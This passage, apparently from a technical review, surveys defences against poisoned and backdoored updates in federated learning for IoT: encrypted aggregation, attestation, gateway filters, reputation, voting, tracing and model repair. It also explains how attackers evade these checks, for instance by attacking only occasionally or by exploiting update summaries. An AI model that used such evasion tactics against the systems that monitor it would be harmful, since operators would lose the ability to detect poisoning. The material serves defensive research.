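The server adds the three messages and gets −1.86, the correct sum of the updates. It learns nothing useful from the individual messages, since real systems choose the secret numbers at random from a very large range. These systems can also recover the sum if a device drops out halfway.

Secure aggregation hides the attacker's update along with the honest ones, so the server can no longer tell that C sent −2.00. It can't sort the values for a median, measure distances for Krum or FedTether, or compare each update with a trusted one. It also can't shorten an oversized update, and a compromised client won't shorten its own.

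An operator can securely sum the updates within small groups of devices and then take the median of the group totals, though this gives up some privacy. The method has the same weakness as taking medians at two levels.

### Checking updates without reading them

*SecureDyn-FL* adds a trusted auditor to try to keep updates private from the server while still filtering out manipulated ones. Clients encrypt their updates with a scheme that lets the server add them up without decrypting them. Before the server adds them, the auditor groups the updates statistically and measures how far each lies from its group and how much that distance has changed since the previous round. It uses these measurements to accept, down-weight or reject each update.

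In a test with 20 clients and very uneven data, malicious clients scaled up their updates. Accuracy was 97.1% with SecureDyn-FL and 45.1% with plain averaging. When malicious clients relabelled benign traffic instead, accuracy was 97.4% with plain averaging and 96.7% with SecureDyn-FL, but it fell to 45.9% with the trimmed mean, a rule designed to resist manipulated updates.

The paper doesn't make clear how private the audit is. One part has the auditor generate every client's public and private keys, which would let it read all the updates. Another part says that no single party holds the complete key information, but doesn't explain how the auditor then measures distances between encrypted updates. If the auditor can read them, the design moves the privacy risk from the server to the auditor. The paper also excludes adaptive attacks and any cooperation between clients. Its graphs comparing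 training speed across detectors use synthetic curves based on final accuracies.

Encryption is slow on small devices and makes their updates much larger. With a 2,048-bit key, encrypting one value took 0.098 seconds, apparently on a PC with an Intel i7 processor. The intrusion detector in the FedSecure experiments has about 15,000 parameters, so encrypting them one by one would take that PC almost 25 minutes per round, and a home gateway would need longer. If the key length refers to the number that the scheme squares, each encrypted value takes up at least a kilobyte, and the update would grow from 60 kilobytes to about 15 megabytes. Sending fewer parameters or packing several into one encrypted value would reduce both the encryption time and the update size. A gateway that trains once a night might manage this workload, but a battery-powered sensor could not.

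Zero-knowledge proofs can replace the auditor. Such a proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The client proves that its masked update is no longer than the limit $C$, and the server excludes any update without a valid proof. This makes norm bounding possible under secure aggregation. With a limit of 0.20, the gateway sending −2.00 could not produce a valid proof.

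A client sending 0.085 could, however, because its update has an ordinary size. So could a client using ALIE or another attack that stays within the honest range. A proof about one client's update also can't replace a median or Krum, which compare updates across clients.

The device must produce the proof itself, whereas the server can measure a readable update without any extra work by the device. In a simple version, the device proves that each parameter lies within a permitted range, which requires 15,000 such statements per round for the FedSecure detector. More efficient versions combine many statements into one proof or check only random combinations of parameters. Even so, every honest device does extra cryptographic work in every round, and the proofs exclude only the crudest attacks.

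## Monitoring devices, data and updates at the edge

A combining rule uses only the numbers that clients send, and those in a manipulated update can look ordinary. Monitoring adds other evidence, such as which program a device ran, which traffic went into its training data and how its updates changed from round to round. Dang and colleagues recommend attestation and light filtering close to the devices; buffering, rate limits and anomaly screening at the gateway; and aggregation with record-keeping at the edge or cloud server. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the edge server, which rules out any check that depends on them.

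### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a server check which software a device is running without relying on a report from that software. It needs a part of the chip that the main operating system cannot alter. A trusted execution environment (TEE), such as Arm's TrustZone, is a protected area that can run code. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a simpler component that stores keys and measurements.

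According to *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), an attestation report typically contains a hash of the running code, some data about the execution and a signature. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The chip manufacturer endorses the signing key, so the server can tell that the report came from genuine hardware.

A hash identifies the program, but malware can still take over that program while it runs. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, therefore record the training itself. Their system, Sentinel, works like this:

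1. The operator adds tracing code to the training program before distributing it.
2. In each round, the server sends the device the global model and a fresh random number, called the challenge.
3. While the device trains, a recorder in the TEE logs the order in which parts of the program run and how important variables change. The learning rate and the loaded dataset must stay fixed, and the model's weights may change only through the training algorithm.
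4. The recorder signs the log, the update and the challenge together.
5. The server checks the signature and the challenge, compares the log with the expected course of training, and discards the update if anything differs.

The challenge stops a device from resending an old report. The signature covers the update, so malware cannot swap in another update after training.

Zhang and colleagues measured the cost on Raspberry Pi 5 computers. The table shows one pass over 256 examples.

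| Model | Time without attestation | Time with attestation | Extra memory | Size of the log | Server's checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 19.1 s | 20.9 s | 0.4% | 10 KB | 2.1 ms |
| Small image classifier | 2.1 s | 2.4 s | 0.3% | 16 KB | 2.7 ms |
| Larger image classifier | 15.2 s | 18.2 s | 0.3% | 119 KB | 6.2 ms |

Across all the tests, attestation increased training time by 9% to 20% and memory use by less than 1%. Training took between 0.6 and 1.5 GB of memory, which is a bigger obstacle for small devices than the attestation. The log also grows with the amount of training. At the rate in the last row, five passes over 3,000 examples would produce a log of about 7 MB, which the device has to send with its update.

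In a simulated federation of 100 clients, no backdoor succeeded under Sentinel, while success rates reached 70.5% with plain averaging and 99.9% with Krum. The attackers in these tests either redirected the training program or replaced its variables, and Sentinel records both. The tests don't measure how well Sentinel works against attackers who leave the program alone.

### What an unaltered program cannot prove

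Attestation cannot show that sensor data is true. If someone holds a heater next to a temperature sensor, an unaltered program trains correctly on false readings. The 2020 attack on DÏoT would also pass attestation, because the attacker poisoned only the traffic and left the gateway's software unchanged. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Sentinel does not directly defend against physical attacks, including attacks through the sensors.

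The reference the server compares against can also contain malware. Some BADBOX 2.0 devices left the factory infected, and an operator who used the manufacturer's firmware as the reference would approve them. Sentinel also depends on the integrity of the privileged software that manages the device's memory, so it may not detect malware with full control of the operating system.

Many small chips lack the hardware. TPMs are common in PCs, but they protect stored data, not data in main memory during training. A device too weak to train can hand the job to a stronger machine, but then someone has to check that machine. *When FL Clients Cannot Train* (2026), a review of such arrangements for IoT, lists one scheme that trains inside a TEE but reports only simulations and no attestation evidence. Another, for edge nodes, has no way to verify the computation.

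Some systems test devices by sending them challenges. In *FedChallenger* (Moyeen, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), the challenges are encrypted and have known answers. The server multiplies a device's trust score by a fixed factor for each correct answer, divides it for each wrong one, and excludes devices whose score is too low. This keeps out impostors that lack the shared key, but malware on a genuine device can probably use that device's key and answers unless protected hardware guards them.

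### SHeRAA-FL

Ariffin et al. (2025), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks in federated learning based network traffic classification applications*, score attestation in points instead of a simple pass or fail. The clients of their system, SHeRAA-FL, are routers and firewalls that learn to recognise types of traffic.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| The training program is unaltered | 15 |
| The client has the fewest running processes or open ports in its group | 5 |
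| The training data has no suspicious recurring pattern | 5 |
| A test model trained on the client's data is the best in the group | 10 |
| The test model is not the best but has an F1 score of at least 60% | 5 |

The client with the most points acts as its group's aggregator and combines the group's updates. If some clients score below the group's median, they share 20% of the weight and the others share 80%. A client with an altered program must either leave or send its raw data to the aggregator, so that a trusted client can train on it. In the second round, the aggregator tries several rules for combining updates on test data and keeps the most accurate one.

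Ariffin et al. tested the system with six clients, up to four of them malicious. The weighted average in the table is an idealised rule that reduces the weight of clients already known to be malicious.

| Four attackers among six clients | FedAvg | Krum | Weighted average | SHeRAA-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 90.4% | 90.8% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| Accuracy, all labels flipped | 4.7% | 0.4% | 82.4% | 86.4% |
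| Accuracy, model weights set to zero | 46.2% | 40.8% | 85.3% | 90.3% |
| Backdoor success | 60% | 80% | 40% | 0% |

SHeRAA-FL could withstand a malicious majority because it also examined the programs and the data. The weighted average came fairly close against the first two attacks, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from identifying the attackers.

The backdoor figures come from only five attempts each, so 40% means two successes. SHeRAA-FL also did worse than Multi-Krum when three clients flipped the labels of a single traffic class, with an F1 score for that class of 0.86 compared with 0.97.

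With no attack, training took about 25% longer than with the other rules and used 19% more memory. With four attackers, it took 28% longer and used 35% more memory. All six clients ran on one PC with an eight-core processor, a graphics card and a simulated TPM, so these figures are a poor guide to what a home router could handle.

### Filtering at the gateway

Once a gateway has trained on its traffic, no one upstream can tell which packets came from which device, so the gateway is the best place to remove bad data. It can find that data by comparing traffic with a baseline of how each device normally behaves. DÏoT's detector works this way, although the 2020 attack evaded it by adding bad data in small amounts.

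The gateway could also count packets, since the 35% dose in the main 2020 experiment might show up as a jump in a smart plug's daily traffic. Limiting the plug to its usual 3,000 packets would stop the extra packets from raising the gateway's weight in FedAvg, but it would not remove the poison, because a random selection would contain the same share of attack traffic.

Buffering might help more. If the gateway waits a week before training on new traffic, it can delete the whole week's data if a device sets off an alarm before then. Storage is not an obstacle, since 3,000 packets reduced to two-byte symbols take 6 KB. But the model then lags a week behind every firmware update, and an attacker who sets off no alarm for more than a week still gets traffic into the training data. These estimates are based on the published attack, and a real fleet could behave differently.

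Ariffin et al. tested a filter that counts recurring rows of packet bytes in training data and removes any pattern whose count exceeds a threshold. This suited their backdoor, in which each attacker used the same 740-byte pattern in 20,000 samples. The filter could miss malicious traffic that varies from packet to packet. It might also delete normal behaviour that an intrusion detector needs to learn, such as the nearly identical status messages that smart plugs tend to send all day.

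### The memory budget

An edge server can compare a device's latest update with its earlier ones, if it has room for them. A model with one million 32-bit parameters takes 4 MB, so ten rounds from 100 devices take

$$10 \times 100 \times 4\ \text{MB} = 4\ \text{GB}$$

The history of full updates would take 4 GB, half the memory of an 8 GB Jetson Orin Nano, a small edge computer. The server could keep the history on disk, but would have to read it back for every comparison. Reducing each update to 1,000 numbers shrinks the history to 4 MB.

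| What the server keeps per update | Size | 100 devices, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All one million parameters | 4 MB | 4 GB |
| 1,000 numbers | 4 KB | 4 MB |
| 1,000 bits | 125 bytes | 125 KB |
| Five numbers | 20 bytes | 20 KB |

The server still needs the current round's 100 full updates, or 400 MB, until it has decided which ones to combine.

Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Before You Fetch*, use Count Sketch to shorten models. It randomly assigns each parameter to one of a fixed number of buckets, and randomly adds it to or subtracts it from that bucket's total. These totals form the model's sketch, and the distance between two sketches is close to the distance between the full models. With 1,000 buckets, the error in the squared distance is typically around 4%.

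The study examined devices that exchange models directly, some of them gateways on slow mobile connections. Each device first sends its neighbours a 400-number sketch of its model, which has about 834,000 parameters, and they download the full model only if the sketch looks acceptable. Under attack, the devices sent 70% as much data as in a full exchange. On emulated edge and cloud links, a round took 61% as long as with BALANCE, the neighbour filter described earlier.

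Fewer of these papers include measurements on real edge hardware than the devices they name would suggest. *FedTrident* (2026), a defence for vehicles that classify road conditions, reports that a Jetson Orin Nano can run a small image model in 17 milliseconds with about 17 MB of memory. But the 100 vehicles in its federated training were simulated on a data-centre graphics card.

### What a short summary misses

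Reducing a million numbers to 1,000 by adding and subtracting them leaves at least 999,000 independent directions in which an update can change without changing the summary. For example, if two parameters share a bucket and both enter with a plus sign, an attacker can raise one by 5 and lower the other by 5 without changing the bucket's total. This works for a randomly chosen pair with a probability of 1 in 2,000, but an attacker who knows the bucket and sign assignments can choose a pair for which it always works.

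Rangwala and colleagues therefore draw a new assignment in each round, after every device has committed to its model by publishing a hash. They also check each full model after downloading it and ban a device whose model does not match its sketch. An edge server has an easier task because it receives full updates and can compute the sketches itself with a secret assignment. But to compare sketches from different rounds, it has to keep using the same assignment, and an attacker might learn something about that assignment by observing which updates the server rejects. The server could instead change the assignment every round and store only the distances between clients.

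Secrecy does not help against small changes, because an error of 4% can easily hide a backdoor that accounts for only 1% of an update's squared length.

Shorter summaries of an update lose more information. *LSHFed* (2025) converts each update into bits, each recording which side of a randomly placed plane the update lies on, and compares them with a benchmark from the previous round. The bits depend only on the update's direction, so multiplying an update by 100 doesn't change them, and the server has to check its length separately.

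The five-number summary comes from *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*. The server compresses each update with a fixed algorithm that discards some detail, then measures how much the update shrinks and how the compression distorts it. With 9 of 25 clients malicious, this method had the best accuracy in 7 of 18 tests and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others. But all clients had similar data, the tests did not include backdoor attacks, and the researchers expect that small manipulations may barely change the five numbers.

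### Tests on held-out data

The server can also run each client's model on examples that no client trained on. *WeiDetect* (2025) does this for network intrusion detectors and looks for clients with unusually poor scores. On one traffic dataset, the shared model kept an F1 score of 94.6% under heavy poisoning, and the server worked almost 13 times as fast as with Multi-Krum.

Suitable test data is hard to get, which is also a problem for FedGreed and FLTrust. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), the server generates artificial examples from the global models of the first rounds. The server must store those models, and if attackers took part from the beginning, the artificial data may reflect their influence.

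In *RIFLE* (Arefijamal, Ahmadlou and colleagues, 2026), IoT devices send the server their models' predictions on a small public dataset, and the server trains a larger model from them. It measures how far each client's predictions differ from its own, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and weights the client by

$$\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{KL}_i}$$

before scaling the weights to add up to one. A client that agrees completely has a divergence of 0 and a raw weight of 1. At a divergence of 3, the weight falls to 0.25, whether the cause is an attack or an unusual home. The server therefore also tracks how the divergence changes between rounds.

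Arefijamal and colleagues warn that outdated test data causes false alarms, because honest clients train on newer data and their updates look harmful when tested on the old examples. In simulations on a powerful graphics card, their method reduced wrongful rejections by up to 87.5% compared with other systems. Like ordinary accuracy tests, all of these checks can miss a backdoor.

### Why most alarms can be false

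Suppose 2 of 100 devices are compromised. A detector catches 90% of compromised devices and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. On average it flags 1.8 compromised devices and 4.9 honest ones, so the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.90}{2 \times 0.90 + 98 \times 0.05} = \frac{1.8}{6.7} \approx 27\%$$

With 2 compromised devices, almost three out of four alarms are about an honest device, even though the detector sounds accurate. This problem usually doesn't show up in experiments because they include so many attackers. With 20 compromised devices, 82% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

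*FIDELIS* (2025) reports a detection rate of 95% to 100% and an F1 score of about 70% to 75% when a quarter of the clients are malicious. Those figures imply that the detector also flagged about a quarter of the honest clients. If only 2 of 100 devices in a fleet were compromised, the same error rates would mean that only about 8% of alarms were correct.

### Reputation over many rounds

A server can avoid many false alarms by using each device's history. If 5% of honest devices are wrongly flagged each round, and they are different devices each time, an honest device has a 79% chance of at least one flag in 30 rounds. A server that banned devices after their first flag would therefore soon lose most of them. If it acted only on devices with at least five flags in ten rounds, it would almost never exclude an honest one, and it would still catch nearly every device that attacks in all ten.

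The same 5% could also mean that the detector flags the same five unusual homes in every round. History then makes things worse, because each round adds to the evidence against them. A simple reputation score illustrates this:

$$r_{t+1} = 0.9\,r_t + 0.1\,s_t$$

Here $s_t$ is 1 if the device passes the check in round $t$ and 0 if the detector flags it. The table gives the level the score settles around.

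| Device | Rounds with a flag | Long-run reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, flagged at random | 5% | 0.95 |
| Compromised, attacks in every round | 90% | 0.10 |
| Compromised, attacks in one round out of ten | 13.5% | 0.87 |
| Honest, but unusual in every round | 100% | 0.00 |

A device that attacks only occasionally has a much better reputation than an honest device in a household with unusual traffic. Attacking in one round out of ten can be enough to keep a backdoor in the model, since some backdoors survive for dozens or hundreds of rounds.

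*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) tracks the training error that each client reports and reduces a flagged client's weight for several rounds. The malicious client in its experiment manipulated its reported error, which produced sudden spikes that exposed it. A client that poisons its update but reports a believable error would not produce these spikes.

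Hardware problems can also damage an honest device's reputation. Shrestha, Sharif and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thermo-FL* that an overheated device may look as unreliable as an attacker because it slows down, misses deadlines or takes part less often. Their system lets a hot device train fewer layers and send fewer parameters, and the server then checks the length and direction of these partial updates. They tested it in simulation and on physical Jetson devices. The system relies on devices reporting their true temperature, but a compromised device could report a false one.

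### Voting among edge servers

Several edge servers can vote on whether to accept an update. If five servers each use the detector from the example and make independent errors, a majority flags an honest device 0.1% of the time and a compromised one 99% of the time. About 95% of alarms would then be correct, compared with 27% for a single server.

Making the servers' votes independent is difficult. Five servers that apply the same rule to the same update make the same mistakes, so voting doesn't help unless they use different evidence, such as separate test data. Sending 100 updates of 4 MB each to four additional servers also adds 1.6 GB of traffic per round and exposes each device's update to more machines. An attacker who controls three of the five servers decides every vote.

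*Edge-based Federated Learning to Enhance the Security of IoT* uses edge nodes as voters and reports better accuracy under poisoning on a network intrusion dataset, with both evenly and unevenly distributed data. Some systems record the votes on a blockchain and reward or punish the voters. Moyeen and colleagues caution that this can cause considerable processing delays.

| Place and check | What it observes | Main cost | What escapes it | Evidence |
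|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device: attestation | Program, settings and course of training | 9–20% more training time; special hardware | False sensor data, infected reference firmware | Raspberry Pi 5, with simulated attacks |
| Device and gateway: SHeRAA-FL | Program, open ports, data patterns, test results | 25–28% more training time, 19–35% more memory | Varied malicious traffic that an honest gateway records | Six clients and a simulated TPM on one PC |
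| Gateway: baselines and filters | Each device's traffic | Storage, delayed learning | Small doses, a compromised gateway | Recorded traffic in simulations |
| Edge server: history | Changes in each device's updates | 4 GB, or 4 MB with short summaries | Occasional attacks, changes hidden by the summary | Mostly simulations |
| Edge server: held-out data | Each model's errors or predictions | Test data, one test per client | Backdoors whose trigger is missing from the data | Simulations |
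| Several edge servers: voting | The judgments of several servers | Extra traffic, less privacy | Shared errors, a compromised majority | A test on one intrusion dataset |

### Who pays for a false alarm

Excluding suspect devices gives the operator a cleaner average, but a false alarm harms the excluded household. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists damage to a participant's reputation, exclusion from future training and, where a system rewards contributions, lost payments. In SHeRAA-FL, a router that fails the program check must hand over its raw data or leave. That may be acceptable within one company, but in private homes, handing over the data would remove the privacy that was the reason for federated training.

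Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measured which honest clients a filter excludes. They studied a form of federated learning that gives more influence to clients the model serves poorly, so those clients send larger updates. An existing filter based on update magnitude rejected 22% to 36% of the updates from the worst-served fifth of honest clients, and up to 92% under the most harmful attack.

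The researchers' own filter compares updates with a small set of trusted examples, 20 per class. On average, it rejected at most 10% of these updates, except under one attack on a model that sorts news articles, where it rejected 68%. All of these results come from simulations.

Overestimating the number of attackers also hurts honest clients. Sun and colleagues set their filter to remove four updates per round and then reduced the actual number of attackers from four to zero. In the worst case, the share of their intended influence that honest clients kept after filtering fell from 84% to 61%. The model's accuracy remained stable, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice the loss.

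Operators can reduce the harm by checking a device again after an alarm instead of banning it immediately. In the example with 100 devices, only about seven would need a second check. If that check had the same error rates and used independent evidence, it would flag 1.6 compromised devices and 0.2 honest ones on average, so 87% of the remaining alarms would be correct. However, it would also raise the share of compromised devices that go undetected to almost one in five.

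## Checks by receiving devices, tracing and repair

If a manipulated update gets past the server, the honest devices receive the poisoned model. They can test it on their own data, which the server does not have, and reject it. If they miss the problem too, the operator has to discover it while the model is in use, work out which clients caused it and repair the model.

### Voting on each new model

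*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) lets clients vote on each new global model. The server sends the model to ten randomly chosen clients, along with about twenty previously accepted models. Each client runs all of them on its own labelled data and counts, for each class, how many examples each model misses and how many it wrongly assigns to that class. Honest training changes these error rates a little from round to round. If the latest change is an outlier compared with earlier ones, the client votes to reject the new model. If at least a set number of clients, for example five of the ten, vote to reject it, the server discards it and returns to the previous model.

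The vote concerns only the combined model, so it also works with secure aggregation.

Compromised clients can also vote. If two of the ten voters are compromised and the quorum is five votes to reject, they can block a good model only if at least three honest voters also wrongly reject it. Five of the eight honest voters must detect a poisoned model to stop it. If 20 of 100 gateways are compromised, five or more of them will be among the ten voters in about one round in 40, and they can then reject any model.

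In tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, a single client tried to replace the global model with a backdoored one. The voters caught every attempt and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of the clean models. A server testing alone on its own small dataset wrongly rejected 11% to 19%. At the voters' rate, a fleet that trains once a night would lose about ten nights of training a year, because each rejection also discards the honest updates.

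How well the voters detect attacks depends heavily on the number of earlier models they use. With ten instead of twenty, they missed every attack on a set of handwritten characters. With thirty, they missed up to 60% of the attacks on CIFAR-10.

Sending twenty models of 10 MB each uses about 200 MB per voter, and the researchers expect compression to reduce this to 20 MB. The intrusion detector in the FedSecure tests is about 60 KB, so twenty copies would take up 1.2 MB. Timing is a bigger problem for gateways. To avoid sending an extra message, the clients in BaFFLe vote on a model at the start of the next training round. Gateways that used each new model immediately would already be running it by then, so they would have to keep the old model until the vote is over.

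### Backdoors that no voter can see

None of the voters in these tests had examples of the backdoor. They still caught it, because planting it also changed the model's errors on ordinary images. An attacker can try to avoid this by first testing the poisoned model on the compromised client's own data. Andreina and colleagues tested this attack too. The server and clients voting together caught every attempt, because the attacker could not predict how the model would behave on other people's data. The server alone missed a third of the attempts in two of three set-ups.

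A backdoor that leaves no such trace will pass, however many clients vote. Let $D_1, \dots, D_n$ be the voters' datasets, and suppose that

$$G_{\text{poisoned}}(x) = G_{\text{clean}}(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in D_1 \cup \dots \cup D_n$$

The two models then make the same errors on all the data anyone checks, so any honest voter who rejected the poisoned model would also have rejected the clean one.

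This could easily happen with a DÏoT-style detector, because homes without the malware have none of its packets to test on. The gateway in a home with an infected plug might even rate the poisoned model higher. It has no labels, so it would treat the malware's packets as normal traffic, which the poisoned model predicts better.

Slow poisoning could also be harder to detect than the sudden replacement in these tests. Voters compare each new model with previously accepted ones, so a series of small changes could gradually shift the baseline for that comparison.

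### FL-WBC

Honest devices can also try to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *FL-WBC* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that an attack's effect persists in parameters that honest training leaves alone. For one device and one training step, its estimate of the effect $\delta$ simplifies to

$$\delta_{\text{new}} = (I - \eta H)\,\delta_{\text{old}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of a training step, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $H$ is the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes with the parameters. If $H\delta_{\text{old}}$ is zero, training does not correct the effect at all. This is the case $k = 0$ in the earlier toy model.

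Calculating $H$ would take far too much computing power, so each honest device uses a shortcut. After every training step, it compares how far each parameter moved with how far it moved in the previous step. A small difference suggests that honest training has little effect on that parameter, so the device adds random noise to it. The device mostly leaves alone the parameters that honest training is actively adjusting.

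In the tests, five of the ten participants in an attack round were malicious and tried to make the model misclassify one image. The researchers counted the model as recovered once its confidence in the wrong answer fell below 50%. Recovery took one round with evenly mixed data and up to five with uneven data, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than 5%. With noise on all parameters, recovery took more than five rounds with evenly mixed data and more than ten with uneven data, for the same loss of accuracy.

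The attack in these tests used no trigger. The researchers expected the method to also work against backdoors that use one, but later work gives reasons for caution. In the *Neurotoxin* experiments, a backdoor in rarely changed parameters lasted for dozens of rounds despite added noise, although the type of noise and the task were different. *SPA* hides its backdoor among features that honest training uses, so FL-WBC would probably add little noise there.

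The noise may also harm households with unusual devices. A parameter that is useless for one gateway's traffic may be essential for another's, and the first gateway cannot detect this.

### Poor performance without an attacker

Uneven data can do the same damage to a model as an attack, so an honest device that receives a bad model may suspect an attack when there was none. Villegas-Ch (2026), in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, trained an anomaly detector on data from IoT and medical devices, once centrally and once with FedAvg. The study examined differences between clients' data and involved no poisoning.

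| Measure | Central training | Federated training |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, the share of anomalies that the detector finds | 0.993 | 0.530 |
| Recall on medical devices | – | 0.290 |

A hospital whose detector misses 71% of anomalies would have good reason to suspect sabotage.

The federated model still separated anomalous from normal behaviour. Its AUC was 0.995, so a random anomaly scored higher than a random normal example 99.5% of the time. Most of the missed anomalies therefore probably scored just below the alarm threshold. If so, adjusting the threshold for each kind of device could help far more than searching for an attacker.

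### Tracing clients from one mistake

A specific wrong answer from the model is better evidence than a low score. For example, a resident might discover that a camera has been infected for weeks and that the gateway accepted its traffic as normal. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents FLForensics, which uses one such misclassified input to find the clients that poisoned the model.

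During training, the server stores the global model and all clients' updates at regular intervals, by default every ten rounds. After someone finds a misclassified input $x$ with the wrong answer $y$, the server gives each client $i$ a score:

$$s_i = -\sum_{t \in \Omega} \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^{\top} \Delta_{i,t}$$

$\Omega$ is the set of stored rounds in which the client took part, $\alpha_t$ is the server's learning rate and $\Delta_{i,t}$ is the client's update. The loss $\ell$ is low when the model confidently gives the wrong answer $y$. A positive score therefore means the client's updates together pushed the model towards that mistake.

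An honest client can also score high if it has many examples of class $y$, because these make the model more likely to predict $y$ for any input. FLForensics therefore computes a second score, $s'_i$, for a random input with the same label. These honest clients score high on both, while attackers score high mainly on the first.

Suppose a group of attackers averages 0.9 on the first score and 0.1 on the second, and an equally large group of honest clients averages 0.6 and 0.8. The ratio of the second score to the first is 0.11 for the attackers, 1.33 for the honest clients, and (0.1 + 0.8)/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6 for both groups combined. The method flags the group whose ratio is below the combined ratio, which here is the attackers.

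In the main CIFAR-10 tests, 20 of 100 clients were malicious. FLForensics identified all 20 when they used scaled updates or the ALIE attack, and it flagged no honest clients. It missed two when the backdoor relied on rare inputs. Across all five datasets, it wrongly flagged at most about 4% of honest clients. The median and FLAME had failed to stop the scaled and ALIE backdoors on CIFAR-10, so tracing can still identify malicious clients after filtering has failed.

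Attackers can make tracing harder by attacking less often, as a test with scaled updates shows.

| Chance that a malicious client attacks in a round | Backdoor success | Malicious clients missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.2% | 0% |
| 80% | 61.2% | 5% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 10% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 35% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that an attacker must choose between a backdoor that works and one that escapes tracing. But a backdoor that works one time in five may be enough for malware that can try again on thousands of devices.

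The method does not work for untargeted attacks, because the inputs the model gets wrong then look much alike. It also requires knowing that the mistake came from a backdoor. In a test with 50 backdoor inputs and 50 ordinary mistakes, an extra check correctly identified 96% of the backdoor inputs and 98% of the ordinary mistakes. But if only one reported mistake in 100 came from a backdoor, about two thirds of the inputs the check flagged as backdoor inputs would be ordinary mistakes.

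If a compromised plug is behind an honest gateway, tracing could at best identify the gateway, because the gateway is the client whose updates the server stored. Someone would then have to search the home for the infected device.

### Rolling back or subtracting the damage

The simplest repair is to return to an older global model. This takes little computation, but *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that the server does not know in which round the attack began. An operator who has a misclassified input could run it through the saved models to see when the mistake first appeared, but the poisoning may have begun well before that. If the attacker took part from the first round, there is no clean version to return to. Rollback also discards everything the model has learned from uncompromised devices since the older version was saved.

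Excluding attackers leaves their past contributions in the model, so *FedTrident*, the defence for vehicles that classify road conditions, removes those contributions too. The server could do this by subtraction if it kept a running total of what each client had added.

In the toy model, subtracting the attacker's contributions can increase the error. Over 20 rounds, the attacker added 20 × 0.1 = 2.0 to the parameter, but honest training corrected a fifth of the displacement each round, leaving only 0.49. Subtracting the full 2.0 would move the parameter to −1.51, about three times as far from its proper value as before. Subtraction is exact only if honest training corrected nothing, so a repaired model usually needs more honest training afterwards.

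### Retraining and FedRecover

Training a new model without the suspects avoids this problem, but every honest device has to repeat all the work. FedRecover reduces that work by having the server estimate most of the updates. It starts from the original untrained model and repeats the training without the suspects. For each remaining client, it calculates

$$\hat g_t^{\,i} = \bar g_t^{\,i} + \tilde H_t^{\,i}\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

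$\bar g_t^{\,i}$ is the gradient that the client sent in round $t$ of the original training, $\bar w_t$ is the old global model and $\hat w_t$ is the rebuilt one. The matrix $\tilde H_t^{\,i}$ approximates the client's Hessian and adjusts the old gradient for the difference between the two models. In tests without this adjustment, the rebuilt models were little better than random guessing.

Estimation errors accumulate, so the clients still compute real updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, and in the last five. That comes to about 220 rounds in a training run of 2,000. The server also requests a real update whenever an estimate looks abnormally large.

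In a test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 clients had planted a backdoor that worked every time. Both FedRecover and full retraining reduced its success rate to 1%, with an error rate of 7% on ordinary images. Clients did 88% less work with FedRecover than with full retraining.

This requires storage and computation on the server. The experiments needed up to 200 GB of storage, and Cao and colleagues estimate about 100 TB for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds. A fleet of 100 gateways with a 60 KB model and one round a night would need much less, about 2.2 GB for a year of updates.

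Logs of individual updates are also a privacy risk if someone later breaks into the server, and with secure aggregation the server has no individual updates to log. To address these problems, *PDLRecover* (2025) proposes having clients jointly rebuild the model without revealing their past updates to one another.

### The newest repair tests

*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FAUN, a method that starts from the poisoned model instead of an untrained one. FAUN averages each detected attacker's last ten updates and adjusts the average to do as much damage as possible on a small clean dataset. The server subtracts this harmful direction during the first ten repair rounds, while honest clients continue training. Another 40 rounds of ordinary training follow.

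The researchers compared five repairs on handwritten digits after 6 of 20 clients had poisoned the model for 200 rounds. FedEraser and Crab are two other methods that rebuild the model using stored updates. The times are for the backdoor repair.

| Repair | Accuracy after an untargeted attack | Backdoor success | Accuracy after backdoor repair | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 99.8% | 97.8% | – |
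| FAUN | 96.3% | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 s |
| Crab | 93.6% | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 s |
| Full retraining | 97.8% | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 s |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 s |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 s |

FedRecover took longer than the retraining it was meant to replace. This probably doesn't contradict the 88% saving, which counts only the clients' work, because a simulation's total time also includes the time the server spends computing its estimates. Each client in this test also made five passes over its data per round, whereas FedRecover's own main tests used a single batch, which suits its estimates better.

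FAUN was fastest and came close to full retraining, but it needs clean data. It also relies on an attacker's recent updates resembling the harmful ones. If a client planted a durable backdoor months ago and has behaved honestly since, FAUN would have little to subtract.

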